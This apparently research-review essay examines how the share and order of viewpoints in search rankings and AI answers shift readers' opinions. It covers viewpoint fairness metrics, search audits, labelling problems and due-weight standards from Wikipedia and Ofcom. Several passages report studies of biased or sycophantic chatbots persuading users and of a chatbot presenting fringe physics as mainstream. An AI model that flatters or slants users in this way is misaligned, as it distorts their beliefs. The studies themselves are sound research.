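The logarithmic curve predicts fairly well which results people opened, and their opinions tended to shift toward the side whose pages they opened. Among participants who opened any results, the share of opened pages that were supporting correlated at 0.34 with the change in opinion. The correlation could also arise if people who were already moving toward one side opened more of its pages, but participants' initial opinions did not predict which side they clicked on.

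Epstein's group expects order to have an effect on its own because most searches are for simple facts, and people who find the correct answer at the top learn to trust whatever appears there. If this were the main cause, the side ranked at the top should have an advantage even among people who read both sides equally. Draws and colleagues found no effect of order on how opinions changed among 77 participants who had opened as many supporting as opposing pages. With only 77 people, they could have missed a small effect.

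The evidence from lists therefore suggests that share affects beliefs more than order does, and order seems to matter mainly because it determines what people read. Draws and colleagues infer that a list may not need balance at every rank. They suggest a position weight that drops only after every ten results, so that all results on the first page count equally. This seems to give the lower results too much weight, because participants in their own study opened the first result about 55 per cent of the time and the sixth only about 15 per cent, and earlier studies found an even steeper drop. Position weights still predict reasonably well what people read. But the logarithmic curve gives the first result more than three times the weight of the tenth, and this experiment provides no evidence that the first is that much more persuasive to someone who has read both.

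### One-sided answers

When a system writes an answer, it makes most of the choices that a reader of a list makes by clicking. *The Answer Bot Effect*, an early study, compared a biased ranking with and without an answer box above it. Participants opened 21 per cent fewer results with the box. The shift in votes was 48.7 per cent with the box and 44.1 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

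In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Four of the five groups also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary repeated points from the results below it, so it changed the emphasis without adding information.

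People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The summaries changed ratings even though the list was balanced, but their position mattered less. Moving the harms summary from the middle of the page to the top lowered ratings by another 0.26 points, while the corresponding 0.15-point change for the benefits summary could be due to chance. Position made no detectable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Its effect on ratings may partly reflect share rather than order, because people are more likely to read a summary at the top. Participants viewed a static page and answered immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts.

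*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a little-known system in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Participants received AI search answers that favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their opinions, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting. Counting only the arguments for each side would therefore measure the slant but not the flattery.

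The two experiments had conflicting results about who is most at risk. In the voting experiment, people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to slanted content. But Xu and colleagues found in several comparisons that greater trust in AI made a one-sided summary more persuasive.

Conversation can have similar effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants' opinions and public budget allocations moved towards the bias of the chatbot they had talked to, whichever party they supported. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the opinion task used obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, because few people would have firm views on them. Using such topics makes an effect easier to find, as does Epstein's practice of recruiting undecided people. Warnings help here too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive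 Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less if they had first read that its training data leaned towards the opposing party.

Giving a viewpoint a larger share of an answer does not always move readers towards it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and disproportionately offered considerations in favour of what they were already inclined to do. On average, the advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts they surveyed had not expected. One possible reason is that people already know the case for their own leaning, so they learn more from a few opposing points than from many familiar ones. If so, two sides given equal space won't necessarily influence readers equally.

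The clearest evidence that order affects opinions comes from a shopping study. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews and then the reviews themselves, or the reverse, and gave a rating after each step. Everyone saw both sources, so only the order differed. The first source anchored the rating. The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Asking for a rating after the first source may have strengthened the anchor, since people don't like to contradict an answer they have just given. Opinions about products like these are also probably easier to anchor than opinions about contested topics such as zoos.

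### Questions that ask for one side

In a conversation, the share each view gets also depends on what the reader asks. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a topic such as student debt relief, using either an ordinary search engine or a chat system running on GPT-4, and to write a short essay. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

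The researchers counted the queries in which people sought support for their existing view and subtracted those in which they sought support for the opposite view. The difference was 1 per cent of queries with the search engine, 15 per cent with the chat system, and 16 per cent with a version of the chat system that listed its sources. People wrote to the chat system in fuller and more opinionated sentences, which may explain the gap.

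As long as the system itself stayed neutral, opinions hardly changed despite these leading questions, and chat users' essays were no more one-sided than those of search engine users. But when participants later rated two new articles, chat users showed a stronger preference for the one they already agreed with.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted some of the chat systems. When the system shared the participant's opinion, the surplus of one-sided queries was 43 per cent, compared with 16 per cent with a neutral system. A system that took the opposite side made participants' essays more balanced, but not their questions. Bias in the answers can therefore grow over a conversation, because agreeable answers prompt more questions that lean the same way.

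The system's position can also change over a conversation, so a balanced first answer doesn't guarantee that later ones will be balanced. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that ordinary multi-turn chats barely changed people's opinions, but the model's position moved 1.2 points on a five-point scale, away from where it started and towards neutral.

### Links that few readers follow

People rarely click the links in an AI summary, so a good list of sources is unlikely to make up for an unbalanced text. The best data come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. They clicked a link in the summary itself in 1 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without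 a summary. They ended their browsing session in 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

Pew Research Center observed ordinary searches and did not assign summaries at random. Questions and longer queries produce summaries more often, and people may click less after such queries anyway, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference between 8 and 15 per cent. The data also cover all kinds of search, and someone with a serious interest in a dispute may well check more sources. Still, people rarely clicked links on results pages with summaries, whether or not the summaries were the cause.

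Suppose a summary gives opponents of zoos 20 per cent of its text, and each of the 9 per cent of readers who click on something finds a page that makes their total reading evenly split between the two sides. The opponents' average share of what people read then rises only to 22.7 per cent, and for the other 91 per cent of readers it stays at 20.

Links may even make an unbalanced text more convincing. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Search* that, in their large experiment, adding references to AI search answers increased people's trust in them, even when the references were wrong or invented. Careful readers can use a source list to check the answer, but for most readers the text itself has to be balanced.

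The evidence that share changes what readers believe is therefore good for both ranked lists and written answers, although the experiments on answers mostly used texts that took one side entirely. None of them compared an answer split 60 to 40 with one split evenly, so the effect of a modest imbalance is unknown. There is also evidence that order matters when one display comes before another, such as a summary before the material it summarises, but the effect on public issues was small. No experiment described here changed only the order of the arguments in an AI answer. A metric that discounts an answer's second paragraph the way search metrics discount the second result would be using a curve that describes which links people open, rather than how paragraph order affects belief.

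## Treating viewpoints as groups in search results

If people's opinions depend on how much of each side they read, an auditor of a search engine needs to measure how evenly a list of results treats the sides. In 2017 the computer scientists Yang and Stoyanovich published three fair-ranking metrics for detecting whether a ranking of people puts a protected group, such as women, below everyone else. In their study of the zoo question, Draws and colleagues kept most of the arithmetic but replaced the group of people with a group of documents that share a viewpoint.

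### The same mix in every top portion

Each document gets one label on the seven-point scale, and an auditor can then group the documents in two ways. Binomial viewpoint fairness protects one viewpoint. For the zoo question, documents labelled −3, −2 or −1 might form the protected group, and all other documents, including neutral ones, the second group. Multinomial viewpoint fairness protects all seven labels at once, which suits an auditor who doesn't know in advance which viewpoint the search engine might favour.

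Both versions aim for statistical parity, which means a document's viewpoint doesn't influence its position. An auditor sees only the finished list and can't observe that influence, so Draws and colleagues instead check whether the mix of viewpoints in the top one, top two, top three and so on matches the mix in the whole list.

Metrics based on this standard can show that a viewpoint ranks too low in a list, but not that it is missing. If a search engine drops every opposing page, each top portion of the list has the same mix of viewpoints as the whole list, so the difference between them is zero throughout.

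### Four metrics on one template

All four metrics follow the same template:

score = (1/Z) × [F(1)/log₂2 + F(2)/log₂3 + … + F(N)/log₂(N + 1)].

F(i) is the distance between the mix in the top i documents and the mix in the whole list of N. The divisors are the familiar logarithmic discount, so a distorted mix counts most near the top. Z scales the result, with the aim that 1 stands for the most unfair order. With p for the protected viewpoint's share of the top i documents and q for its share of the whole list, the three binomial metrics are:

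- normalised discounted difference (nDD): F = |p − q|
- normalised discounted ratio (nDR): F = |p/(1 − p) − q/(1 − q)|
- normalised discounted Kullback–Leibler divergence (nDKL): F = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. It grows slowly for small departures and quickly for large ones. Suppose the whole list is evenly split between two sides and one side has 60 per cent of a top portion. That side's share differs from an even split by 0.1, which is 20 per cent of the maximum difference of 0.5, while the divergence is only 3 per cent of its maximum. If one side has 75 per cent, the difference is 50 per cent of its maximum and the divergence is 19 per cent.

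The ratio metric is flawed because it gives a top portion containing only protected documents the same value as one containing none. The ratio has a zero denominator when every document is protected, and the rule is to set it to 0. For the zoo order AAABBB, where A is a supporting page and B is an opposing page, the total before scaling is 2.55 if the opponents are the protected group and 3.19 if the supporters are.

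For all seven labels at once, Draws and colleagues propose a fourth metric, the normalised discounted Jensen–Shannon divergence (nDJS). P is now the list of seven shares in the top i documents, Q the list of seven shares overall, and R the midpoint between them:

F = ½ KL(P, R) + ½ KL(Q, R), with R = ½(P + Q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all the labels. KL could handle seven labels by itself, but finding the most unfair order, which Z requires, becomes very expensive. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1, so that bound can do the scaling. It reaches 1 only when two mixes have nothing in common, however, and a top portion always shares viewpoints with the list it comes from. Real scores therefore stay low. The metric also ignores the order of the scale, and treats −3 and −2 as no closer together than −3 and +3.

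### What the simulation detected

Draws and colleagues tested the metrics on artificial lists of 700 labels. In the first of three distributions, each of the seven possible labels appeared 100 times, so 300 of the 700 opposed zoos. The second had 240 opposing labels and the third 180. A program filled each list from the top by drawing labels at random, weighting opposing labels by 1.0001 − α and the rest by 1.0001 + α. The bias setting α ran from −1 to 1 in 21 steps. At 0, every label had the same chance of coming next. At 0.5, a non-opposing label was three times as likely to come next as an opposing one, and at 1 the opposing labels nearly always came last. They averaged the results over 1,000 lists for each setting and distribution.

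For nDJS, the program favoured or disfavoured one randomly chosen opposing label against the other six.

| Metric | No bias | Protected viewpoint pushed up | Protected viewpoint pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDD | 0.08 | 1 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| nDR | 0.04 | above 1 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| nDKL | 0.03 | 1 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| nDJS | 0.03 | 0.18 to 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

Every metric rose as bias increased in either direction. The difference metric best separated mild levels of bias, and the Kullback–Leibler metric best separated severe ones, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Draws and colleagues recommend the difference metric for mild bias and for lists with a small minority, and the Kullback–Leibler metric for severe bias in more balanced lists. They advise against the ratio metric, partly because their scaling failed to keep it below 1. To follow this advice, an auditor has to guess how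 biased a list is before choosing a metric, so reporting both recommended metrics seems safer.

All the metrics respond less when a minority viewpoint is pushed down than when it is pushed up, which is a drawback because most auditors are looking for minority viewpoints that have been pushed down. In the third distribution, opposing labels make up 26 per cent of the list. A top portion with none of them differs from the whole list by 26 percentage points, while a top portion made up entirely of them differs by 74. A run of majority pages at the top is also more likely to occur by chance than a run of minority pages.

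### Why short lists score badly

The six zoo pages, three on each side, illustrate the difference metric. In the order AAABBB, supporting pages make up all of the top one, two and three, 75 per cent of the top four, 60 per cent of the top five and half of the top six. These shares differ from one half by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0. Weighted by position, the differences add up to 1.212. No order of these pages has a higher total, so Z is 1.212 and the score is 1.

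In ABABAB the differences are 0.5, 0, 0.167, 0, 0.1 and 0. Their weighted sum is 0.622, which gives a score of 0.51. No other order scores lower. The first page has to support one side or the other, and that alone contributes 0.41. The rest comes from the third and fifth positions, where an odd number of pages can't split evenly.

| Order | Difference metric | Exposure lost by the worse-off side |
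|---|---|---|
| AAABBB | 1.00 | 45% |
| ABABAB | 0.51 | 25% |
| ABBABA | 0.51 | 15% |
| ABBBAA | 0.60 | 10% |

The last column gives the gaps in average exposure calculated earlier. ABBBAA has the smallest gap, but it scores worse than strict alternation on the difference metric because opponents hold three of the top four places. A reader who stops after four pages would also find it less balanced than alternation. Someone interested in the total attention each side receives would prefer the exposure figures.

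The lowest possible score depends heavily on the length of the list. With equal numbers of pages on both sides, it is about 0.10 for a list of 100 pages, 0.39 for ten, 0.51 for six and 0.65 for four. With one page on each side, both orders score 1, the worst possible score. The score also depends on the mix of viewpoints. If eight of ten pages support zoos and the two opposing pages come last, the list scores only 0.44, which is lower than the best possible score for six evenly divided pages.

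A raw score is therefore meaningless without the best (lowest) score possible for a list of the same length and mix. One remedy is to subtract that lowest score and rescale the remaining range to run from 0 to 1. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) does this for the metrics it compares. ABABAB then scores 0 and ABBBAA scores 0.18. Yang and Stoyanovich avoided the problem by comparing only the top 10, 20, 30 and so on with the whole list, but on a page of ten results the top 10 is the whole list, so the score is always zero.

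An AI answer with one paragraph for each side is like the two-page list. One side has to come first, so a score of 1 doesn't show whether the writer favoured it. The metric could be useful only across many answers, where an auditor can check whether the same side keeps coming first.

### Audits of real search results

Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* that fairness metrics add information that relevance scores don't contain. They re-examined 21 entries to a 2020 competition in which systems searched 387,740 arguments from debate websites. They looked at the top five results on 49 topics and treated whichever side had fewer relevant arguments as the protected group. The systems that scored highest on relevance were not necessarily the fairest. The choice of fairness metric also affected which system came out as fairer. The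 difference and Kullback–Leibler metrics gave opposite answers for about 32 per cent of pairs of systems, and the difference and ratio metrics did so for 56 per cent.

Tests on artificial lists confirmed that the Kullback–Leibler metric gives a low unfairness score to rankings that leave out the minority side. When four in five relevant arguments were on one side, a top five drawn entirely from that side scored only 0.15 for unfairness, while one drawn entirely from the minority scored 1.

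The result of an audit also depends on how the auditor groups the documents. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* covers the top ten news results from Google and Bing on 57 topics. Its main score is the total position weight of the supporting pages minus that of the opposing pages, so the sign shows the direction of the bias and zero is ideal. The average score was about +0.11 for each engine, which could be due to chance. Individual lists leaned further, by an average of 1.34 and 1.08 on the two engines, but leans in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A list of ten that strictly alternates between the two sides would lean by 0.50.

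The researchers then regrouped the same pages by ideology. For example, they counted a page in favour of legal abortion as liberal and one in favour of the American embargo against Cuba as conservative. Both engines now leaned liberal, by 0.63 and 0.66, and the lean was unlikely to be due to chance. Neither grouping is wrong, but the same search results could pass an audit based on one and fail an audit based on the other. Despite its stated aim of avoiding false balance, the study also includes the question of whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, on which a list that followed the evidence would count as biased.

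Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, added the reasons behind each stance, which the seven-point scale omits. Each document gets a stance label and any number of seven reasons: inspired, popular, moral, civic, economic, functional and ecological. In the case of school uniforms, better grades are a functional reason and popularity with pupils is a popular one. Their score, normalised discounted viewpoint bias, is the average of three parts:

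- polarity bias, the distance of the average stance from neutral
- stance bias, the Jensen–Shannon distance from an equal share for each of the seven stances
- logic bias, the same kind of distance for the seven reasons, computed within each stance and then averaged

This score compares each top portion of the list with a fixed target instead of with the rest of the list, so it can detect a missing viewpoint. But using it means assuming that each of the seven stances should get one seventh of the results, which needs its own defence.

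The researchers ran 15 queries about atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms on two popular search engines, and six experts labelled the top 50 results in each of the 30 lists. Bias scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.53 in absolute value. The paper's table shows 24 lists leaning towards the supporting side, though its text implies 26. Neutral queries often produced lists as biased as those from one-sided queries, and some queries for opposing material still returned mostly supporting pages.

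The sign of this score can make a small difference in direction look large. For the query "atheism vs theism", one engine scored −0.32 and the other +0.32, but the polarity parts were only −0.07 and +0.03. Nearly all of the score came from uneven coverage of stances and reasons, which has no direction. The formula gave the total the sign of the small polarity part, so the two engines appeared to have strong and opposite biases.

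List length also affects this metric. The researchers acknowledge that stance bias is always high for the first one or two results, because one or two documents can't cover seven stances. By their formula, even the most diverse list of ten has a stance bias of about 0.45, compared with 0.16 for a list of 50. This partly explains why they found the top ten results much more biased than longer portions of the list. Reordering the results to diversify both stances and reasons reduced the average score for the top ten from 0.47 to 0.35, and drawing on all the pages found for a topic reduced it to 0.29.

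Chen and Choi (2024) also found a lean towards the supporting side in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, which tested retrieval systems on about 3,200 disputed questions. The best combination of system and text collection covered every viewpoint in its top five passages for only about 40 per cent of the questions. When a system found only one side, that side was more often the supporting one. The systems also favoured whichever side the query expressed, so the wording of a question is one likely cause of the lean.

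Labelling every page by hand limits the size of such audits. Ziems and colleagues avoid this by having a language model write articles for both sides of a question, converting the articles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finding the main direction along which they differ. They can then place real pages along that direction, and the score measures how widely the pages in each top portion of the ranking are spread. The best model for converting text into numbers put 95 per cent of the test articles on the correct side. Among eight systems, Google had the lowest bias at 0.63, and the others scored between 0.64 and 0.67. In an experiment with readers, the score predicted shifts in opinion only among those who had opened at least one result, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on clicks.

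Recent audits have mostly measured attributes of search results other than stance. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) reports the average political leaning and credibility of results at each of the first ten positions for queries about LGBTIQ+ topics. It found only slight leans for particular engines and countries, such as Google in the United Kingdom, and no consistent bias by rank.

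Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted mentions of parties, politicians and issues before the 2024 European and American elections. In Europe, results from four search engines mentioned the far right more often than polls, past elections or media coverage would predict. In the United States, 83 per cent of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. The share was 62 per cent when the economy was excluded. Answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were more balanced, although they also overrepresented some parties. This method needs no stance labels, but it counts a headline about a party's scandal the same as one about its success.

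An audit of the ranked list may also miss many of the sources an AI summary uses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 29.8 per cent of the websites cited in Google's summaries did not appear on the first page of results.

### Documents with several viewpoints or none

All the metrics that rely on labels assume that each document can be labelled correctly. When the ranked items were people, researchers could usually treat group membership as known. Documents are harder to label because a debate page may contain every viewpoint on the scale, and Draws and colleagues concede that a single label may oversimplify it. Chen and Choi instead record, for each viewpoint, whether a passage contains it. A page can then count for both sides, but the two sides' shares can add up to more than 1, so they can no longer be written as p and 1 − p. A single label would also oversimplify a balanced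 AI answer, which would get a 0 however it divided its space.

The neutral label is also broad. Like zero on the seven-point scale, it covers off-topic, undecided and balanced texts in the labelling instructions of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), though a separate field identifies the off-topic ones. *Voting Booklet Bias* (2023) acknowledges that a lack of evidence for either side doesn't make a text neutral, but calls such texts neutral for simplicity.

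These cases are common. Most of the news results in the audit of Google and Bing were neutral. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, 57 per cent of 798 posts had no stance, 31 per cent were against and 12 per cent in favour. Leaving out the posts with no stance raises the opponents' share from 31 to 72 per cent. The binomial metrics create a similar problem by putting neutral pages in the unprotected group. A balanced overview at the top of the zoo results would count as a place lost by whichever side, opponents or supporters, was the protected group.

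People also disagree about labels. A common measure of agreement, kappa, is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For the Google and Bing audit it was 0.35. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets, it was 0.56, and all three annotators agreed on 63 per cent of the tweets. They mostly disagreed about whether a tweet was clear enough to count as taking a side. Agreement is higher when the texts are one-sided by design. *MultiOpEd* (2021), which pairs opposing perspectives on questions from news editorials, reports 0.81. The six experts in the 2023 study reached 0.90 for stance on a related measure, but only after discussing their disagreements and revising their labels. For the seven reasons, their agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.86.

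In a short list, one wrong label can reverse the conclusion about whether the ranking is fair. If an annotator marks the first result in AAABBB as opposing, the difference metric falls from 1 to 0.52, almost the same as for perfect alternation. Language models make labelling cheaper, and *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) describes using one to apply the seven-point scale. When Chen and Choi tested whether passages contained a given viewpoint, GPT-4 matched the reference labels 89 per cent of the time and a second person 85 per cent. But a model that matches people this closely also reproduces their uncertainty about what counts as neutral.

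Some questions cannot be divided into for and against. Of the questions that Chen and Choi took from the debate website Kialo, 9 per cent were not yes-or-no questions. One asked which service is the best alternative to Twitter. MultiOpEd left 30 of its 1,397 questions unlabelled because they asked why or what, and the Google and Bing audit excluded such questions from the start. They are probably more common than these figures suggest, because debate websites tend to feature questions with two sides. Someone who asks an assistant what a city should do with its old zoo may get five proposals that cannot be placed on a scale from −3 to +3.

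The Jensen–Shannon metric could treat the five proposals as separate groups. Ziems and colleagues suggest measuring several lines of disagreement and reporting, for example, the worst score among them. Both methods require someone to decide first which viewpoints or dimensions to count as distinct, and merging two similar proposals into one changes every share.

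## What share of attention a viewpoint is due

A fairness metric needs a target as well as labels. The difference metric bases its target on the mix of pages in the whole list, the proportional rule bases it on relevance, and the 2023 bias score assumes that each of seven stances should get one seventh of the results. A score measures how far a ranking is from one of these targets, but gives no reason to prefer that target to another.

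### Five targets for the same ten pages

Suppose the candidate set for "Should zoos exist?" contains eight pages in favour and two against. In a poll, the public splits evenly, while 95 per cent of surveyed specialists in conservation and animal welfare are in favour and 5 per cent are against. These figures are invented, but publishers, the public and specialists often differ in this way.

| Target | Supporters' share | Opponents' share |
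|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each viewpoint | 50% | 50% |
| Number of documents | 80% | 20% |
| Relevance, if searchers favour pages they agree with | 80% | 20% |
| Public support | 50% | 50% |
| Expert support | 95% | 5% |

The second row is the result of equal average exposure, since each page can expect a tenth of the attention.

The relevance row doesn't split attention evenly between the two sides, even though the searchers are as evenly divided as the public. If half of them agree with any given page, every page has a relevance of 0.50, and the proportional rule gives all ten equal attention. The opposing pages would have to be four times as relevant as the supporting ones to get half the attention. In the earlier news site example, the same rule reproduced the audience's politics only because each side had ten articles. Relevance can also reflect prejudice. Singh and Joachims note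 that the men's lead of 0.03 in their job applicant example might come from the 3 per cent of employers who are biased against women.

On the logarithmic curve, a list of these ten pages can meet only one of these targets, the 80 to 20 split. The two opposing pages get 36 per cent of the exposure if they are ranked first and second, and 13 per cent if they are ranked ninth and tenth. Even a single opposing page in tenth place, below nine supporting ones, gets 6.4 per cent. To give the opponents 5 per cent, a search engine with ten results per page would have to show some readers no opposing pages.

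The two even splits in the table agree only by coincidence. If next year's poll finds 70 per cent in favour of zoos, the public-support target becomes 70 to 30, while the equal-share target stays at 50 to 50.

### Flooding and splitting

When attention follows the number of documents, a side can gain attention by publishing more. If opponents of zoos wrote two of ten pages and a zoo association adds eight more, the opponents' share falls from 20 to 11 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. If the opponents instead added six pages to the original ten, their share would rise to 50 per cent. Language models have made this tactic, known as flooding, very cheap.

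Systems that write answers from retrieved documents are exposed to the same tactic. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a customised chatbot that drew on a collection of fringe physics papers and presented them as mainstream science. The collection contained only fringe material, so the experiment doesn't show how much flooding it would take to skew answers drawn from a mixed collection.

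Concern about giving some viewpoints too much attention predates AI assistants. When the British communications regulator Ofcom consulted on its broadcasting code, the safety charity RoSPA complained that small but noisy groups often got a disproportionate amount of airtime. Ofcom replied that its impartiality rules would provide enough protection.

Giving each viewpoint an equal share removes the incentive to flood, because a side with a thousand pages gets no more than a side with two. But it rewards splitting one viewpoint into several. Suppose one of the opponents' two pages objects to the suffering of animals and the other to the cost to the city. Counting these as separate viewpoints makes three in total and raises the opponents' share from 50 to 67 per cent with the same two pages. Supporters can split their viewpoint too, and once each of the ten pages counts as a separate viewpoint,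 the shares return to 80 to 20, as under the document rule. The equal-share rule gives no definite result until somebody decides which viewpoints to count. Splitting can be legitimate, since someone worried about suffering and someone worried about cost may want different things done.

Public and expert support are harder to manipulate in these ways, because they are measured by counting people. Publishing new pages doesn't add supporters, and dividing a group into two camps doesn't change its total. But the result depends on who is counted. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a 2017 paper by Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which purported to refute the scientific consensus on climate change. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it.

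Public opinion is also a weak target because polls exist for few of the questions people ask, and their results differ by country and wording. If answers influence opinions, as the experiments on one-sided summaries suggest, the polls a system follows would partly reflect its own earlier answers.

### Who holds the claim

The choice between these targets depends partly on who would be wronged by a bad split. Writers have a fairly modest claim to reach what Singh and Joachims call "willing listeners". An opponent of zoos is owed a fair chance of reaching people who would want to read the page, not everybody's attention. Relevance is a reasonable measure of who would want to read it, so a rule based on documents and their relevance suits this claim. The rule should still count authors, so that eight pages from one zoo association count as one speaker.

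The debate about search neutrality also starts from the people whose pages are ranked. Singh and Joachims report that the term has no agreed definition, but many supporters want search engines to have no editorial policy except that results be comprehensive, impartial and ranked solely by relevance. Singh and Joachims question whether this principle requires listing pages from most to least relevant. Giving pages exposure in proportion to their relevance also uses only relevance, and it spreads attention more evenly. The principle can't support a target of 50 to 50 or 95 to 5, because under it polls and surveys of specialists would be editorial considerations.

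People who hold a view but haven't published anything have a different complaint. In the example, half the public opposes zoos, and they may feel that a system everyone uses treats them as a fringe. Their claim resembles a claim to seats in a parliament, which suggests allotting attention by public support. The claim is weaker for an answer than for a parliament because an answer doesn't decide anything on their behalf. It is weaker still on matters of fact, where a widely held view can be wrong.

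Readers also want help making up their minds, which none of the five targets measures. Someone who has never thought about zoos needs the best case on each side, and each case should be as long as it takes to explain. A reader who already knows one side well might be helped most by an answer mostly about the other.

Readers may also take the space an answer gives each view as a sign of how common that view is. Singh and Joachims give the example of an image search for "CEO", where a searcher may expect the results to show roughly the true proportion of men and women among chief executives. If readers treat an answer about zoos the same way, they will take an even split to mean that opinion is evenly divided, which in the example is true of the public but not of the specialists.

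An answer could in principle meet both needs by giving each side enough room to make its case and stating separately how many people and how many specialists hold each view. A ranked list has no room for such a statement. The evidence is mixed on whether readers would take it in.

### Due weight on Wikipedia

For two decades, Wikipedia's editors have applied a rule called due weight, which requires an article to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence there. How common a view is among the general public or the editors themselves doesn't count. In the zoo example, the poll would be irrelevant, and the eight pages would matter only to the extent that they were reliable. The target would probably be close to the specialists' 95 to 5.

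The rule is proportional only above a lower limit. A minority counts as significant if an editor can easily name prominent adherents. A view held by an extremely small minority generally gets no place until reliable sources take it up, even if it is true and someone can prove it. Editors can give a view undue weight through the amount of text, but also through placement, detail, pictures or the way they set one statement beside another.

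The share also depends on the article's subject. The article on the Earth does not mention modern belief in a flat Earth, while an article about that belief can describe it at length, as long as it makes the accepted view clear. For an assistant, the questions "Should zoos exist?" and "What do opponents of zoos argue?" differ in the same way. Editors do not weigh views on settled facts, which they state directly without attributing them to anyone.

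Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, quotes his January 2002 draft of the policy, which told editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly and not to imply that any one side was correct. The current wording adds "proportionately", so besides knowing which sides exist, an editor must now judge how much support each has and which sources are reliable enough to count.

### Due impartiality in British broadcasting

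British broadcasters must treat political controversies and current public policy with due impartiality. *Section five* of Ofcom's broadcasting code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme, and does not require broadcasters to divide time equally or include every argument. On major controversies, they must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give each due weight, which the code does not quantify.

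Broadcasters can achieve balance within one programme or across a series. Balancing across a series resembles the fairness rules that average exposure over many lists, but it adds a condition to protect the audience. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) explains that people who saw the first programme must be able to choose to see the second, so a programme at three in the morning is very unlikely to balance one at eight in the evening.

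A ruling in December 2026 shows the risk of promising balance later. In February 2024, the channel GB News broadcast a programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered questions from a studio audience. According to RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026), the channel planned similar programmes with other party leaders, but Labour paused its participation after Ofcom announced an investigation. The High Court upheld a £100,000 fine because the channel had no "plan B" and should have made other arrangements. An assistant that draws one-sided answers at random carries a similar risk, because a user who asks only once sees only one side.

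Ofcom's impartiality rules do not cover settled facts, so they do not require a programme that disputes such a fact to present the other side. *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a 90-minute documentary shown on Channel 4 in March 2007, attacked the science of man-made warming in its first four parts. In the fifth, it criticised policies that restrain the use of fossil fuels in poor countries. Ofcom concluded in *Broadcast Bulletin, Issue 114* (2008) that human responsibility for warming was by then broadly settled, like the link between HIV and AIDS. The impartiality rules therefore did not apply to the first four parts, because the science was no longer a matter of political controversy. They did apply to the fifth part, which broke them by including no alternative views on the policies.

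So the exemption allowed a broadcaster to attack a settled finding without giving the other side due weight. Outside news, the only factual test left was whether the programme misled viewers badly enough to be likely to cause harm or offence, and Ofcom decided that it had not. Exempting settled questions from balance doesn't ensure a correct answer, so an assistant would need a separate rule about accuracy.

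Critics dispute how strictly Ofcom enforces these duties. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, reports that the regulator's chair, challenged by MPs about GB News, encouraged two critics to set up a left-wing version of it. Balance would then come from the choice of channels, but Barnett argues that the law requires Ofcom-licensed channels themselves to be impartial. Chatbots could be balanced across the market in the same way, since some companies already sell openly conservative ones. A market of partisan assistants might give both sides equal attention overall while each user hears only one side.

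### The American fairness doctrine and ballot order

From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, enforced a fairness doctrine that required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The doctrine did not require equal time, though a separate law gives election candidates equal opportunities. When the commission applied the doctrine to cigarette advertising in 1967, it required stations to give the case against smoking significant time, but not as much as the advertisements had. The doctrine did not apply to undisputed facts because it covered only controversial issues.

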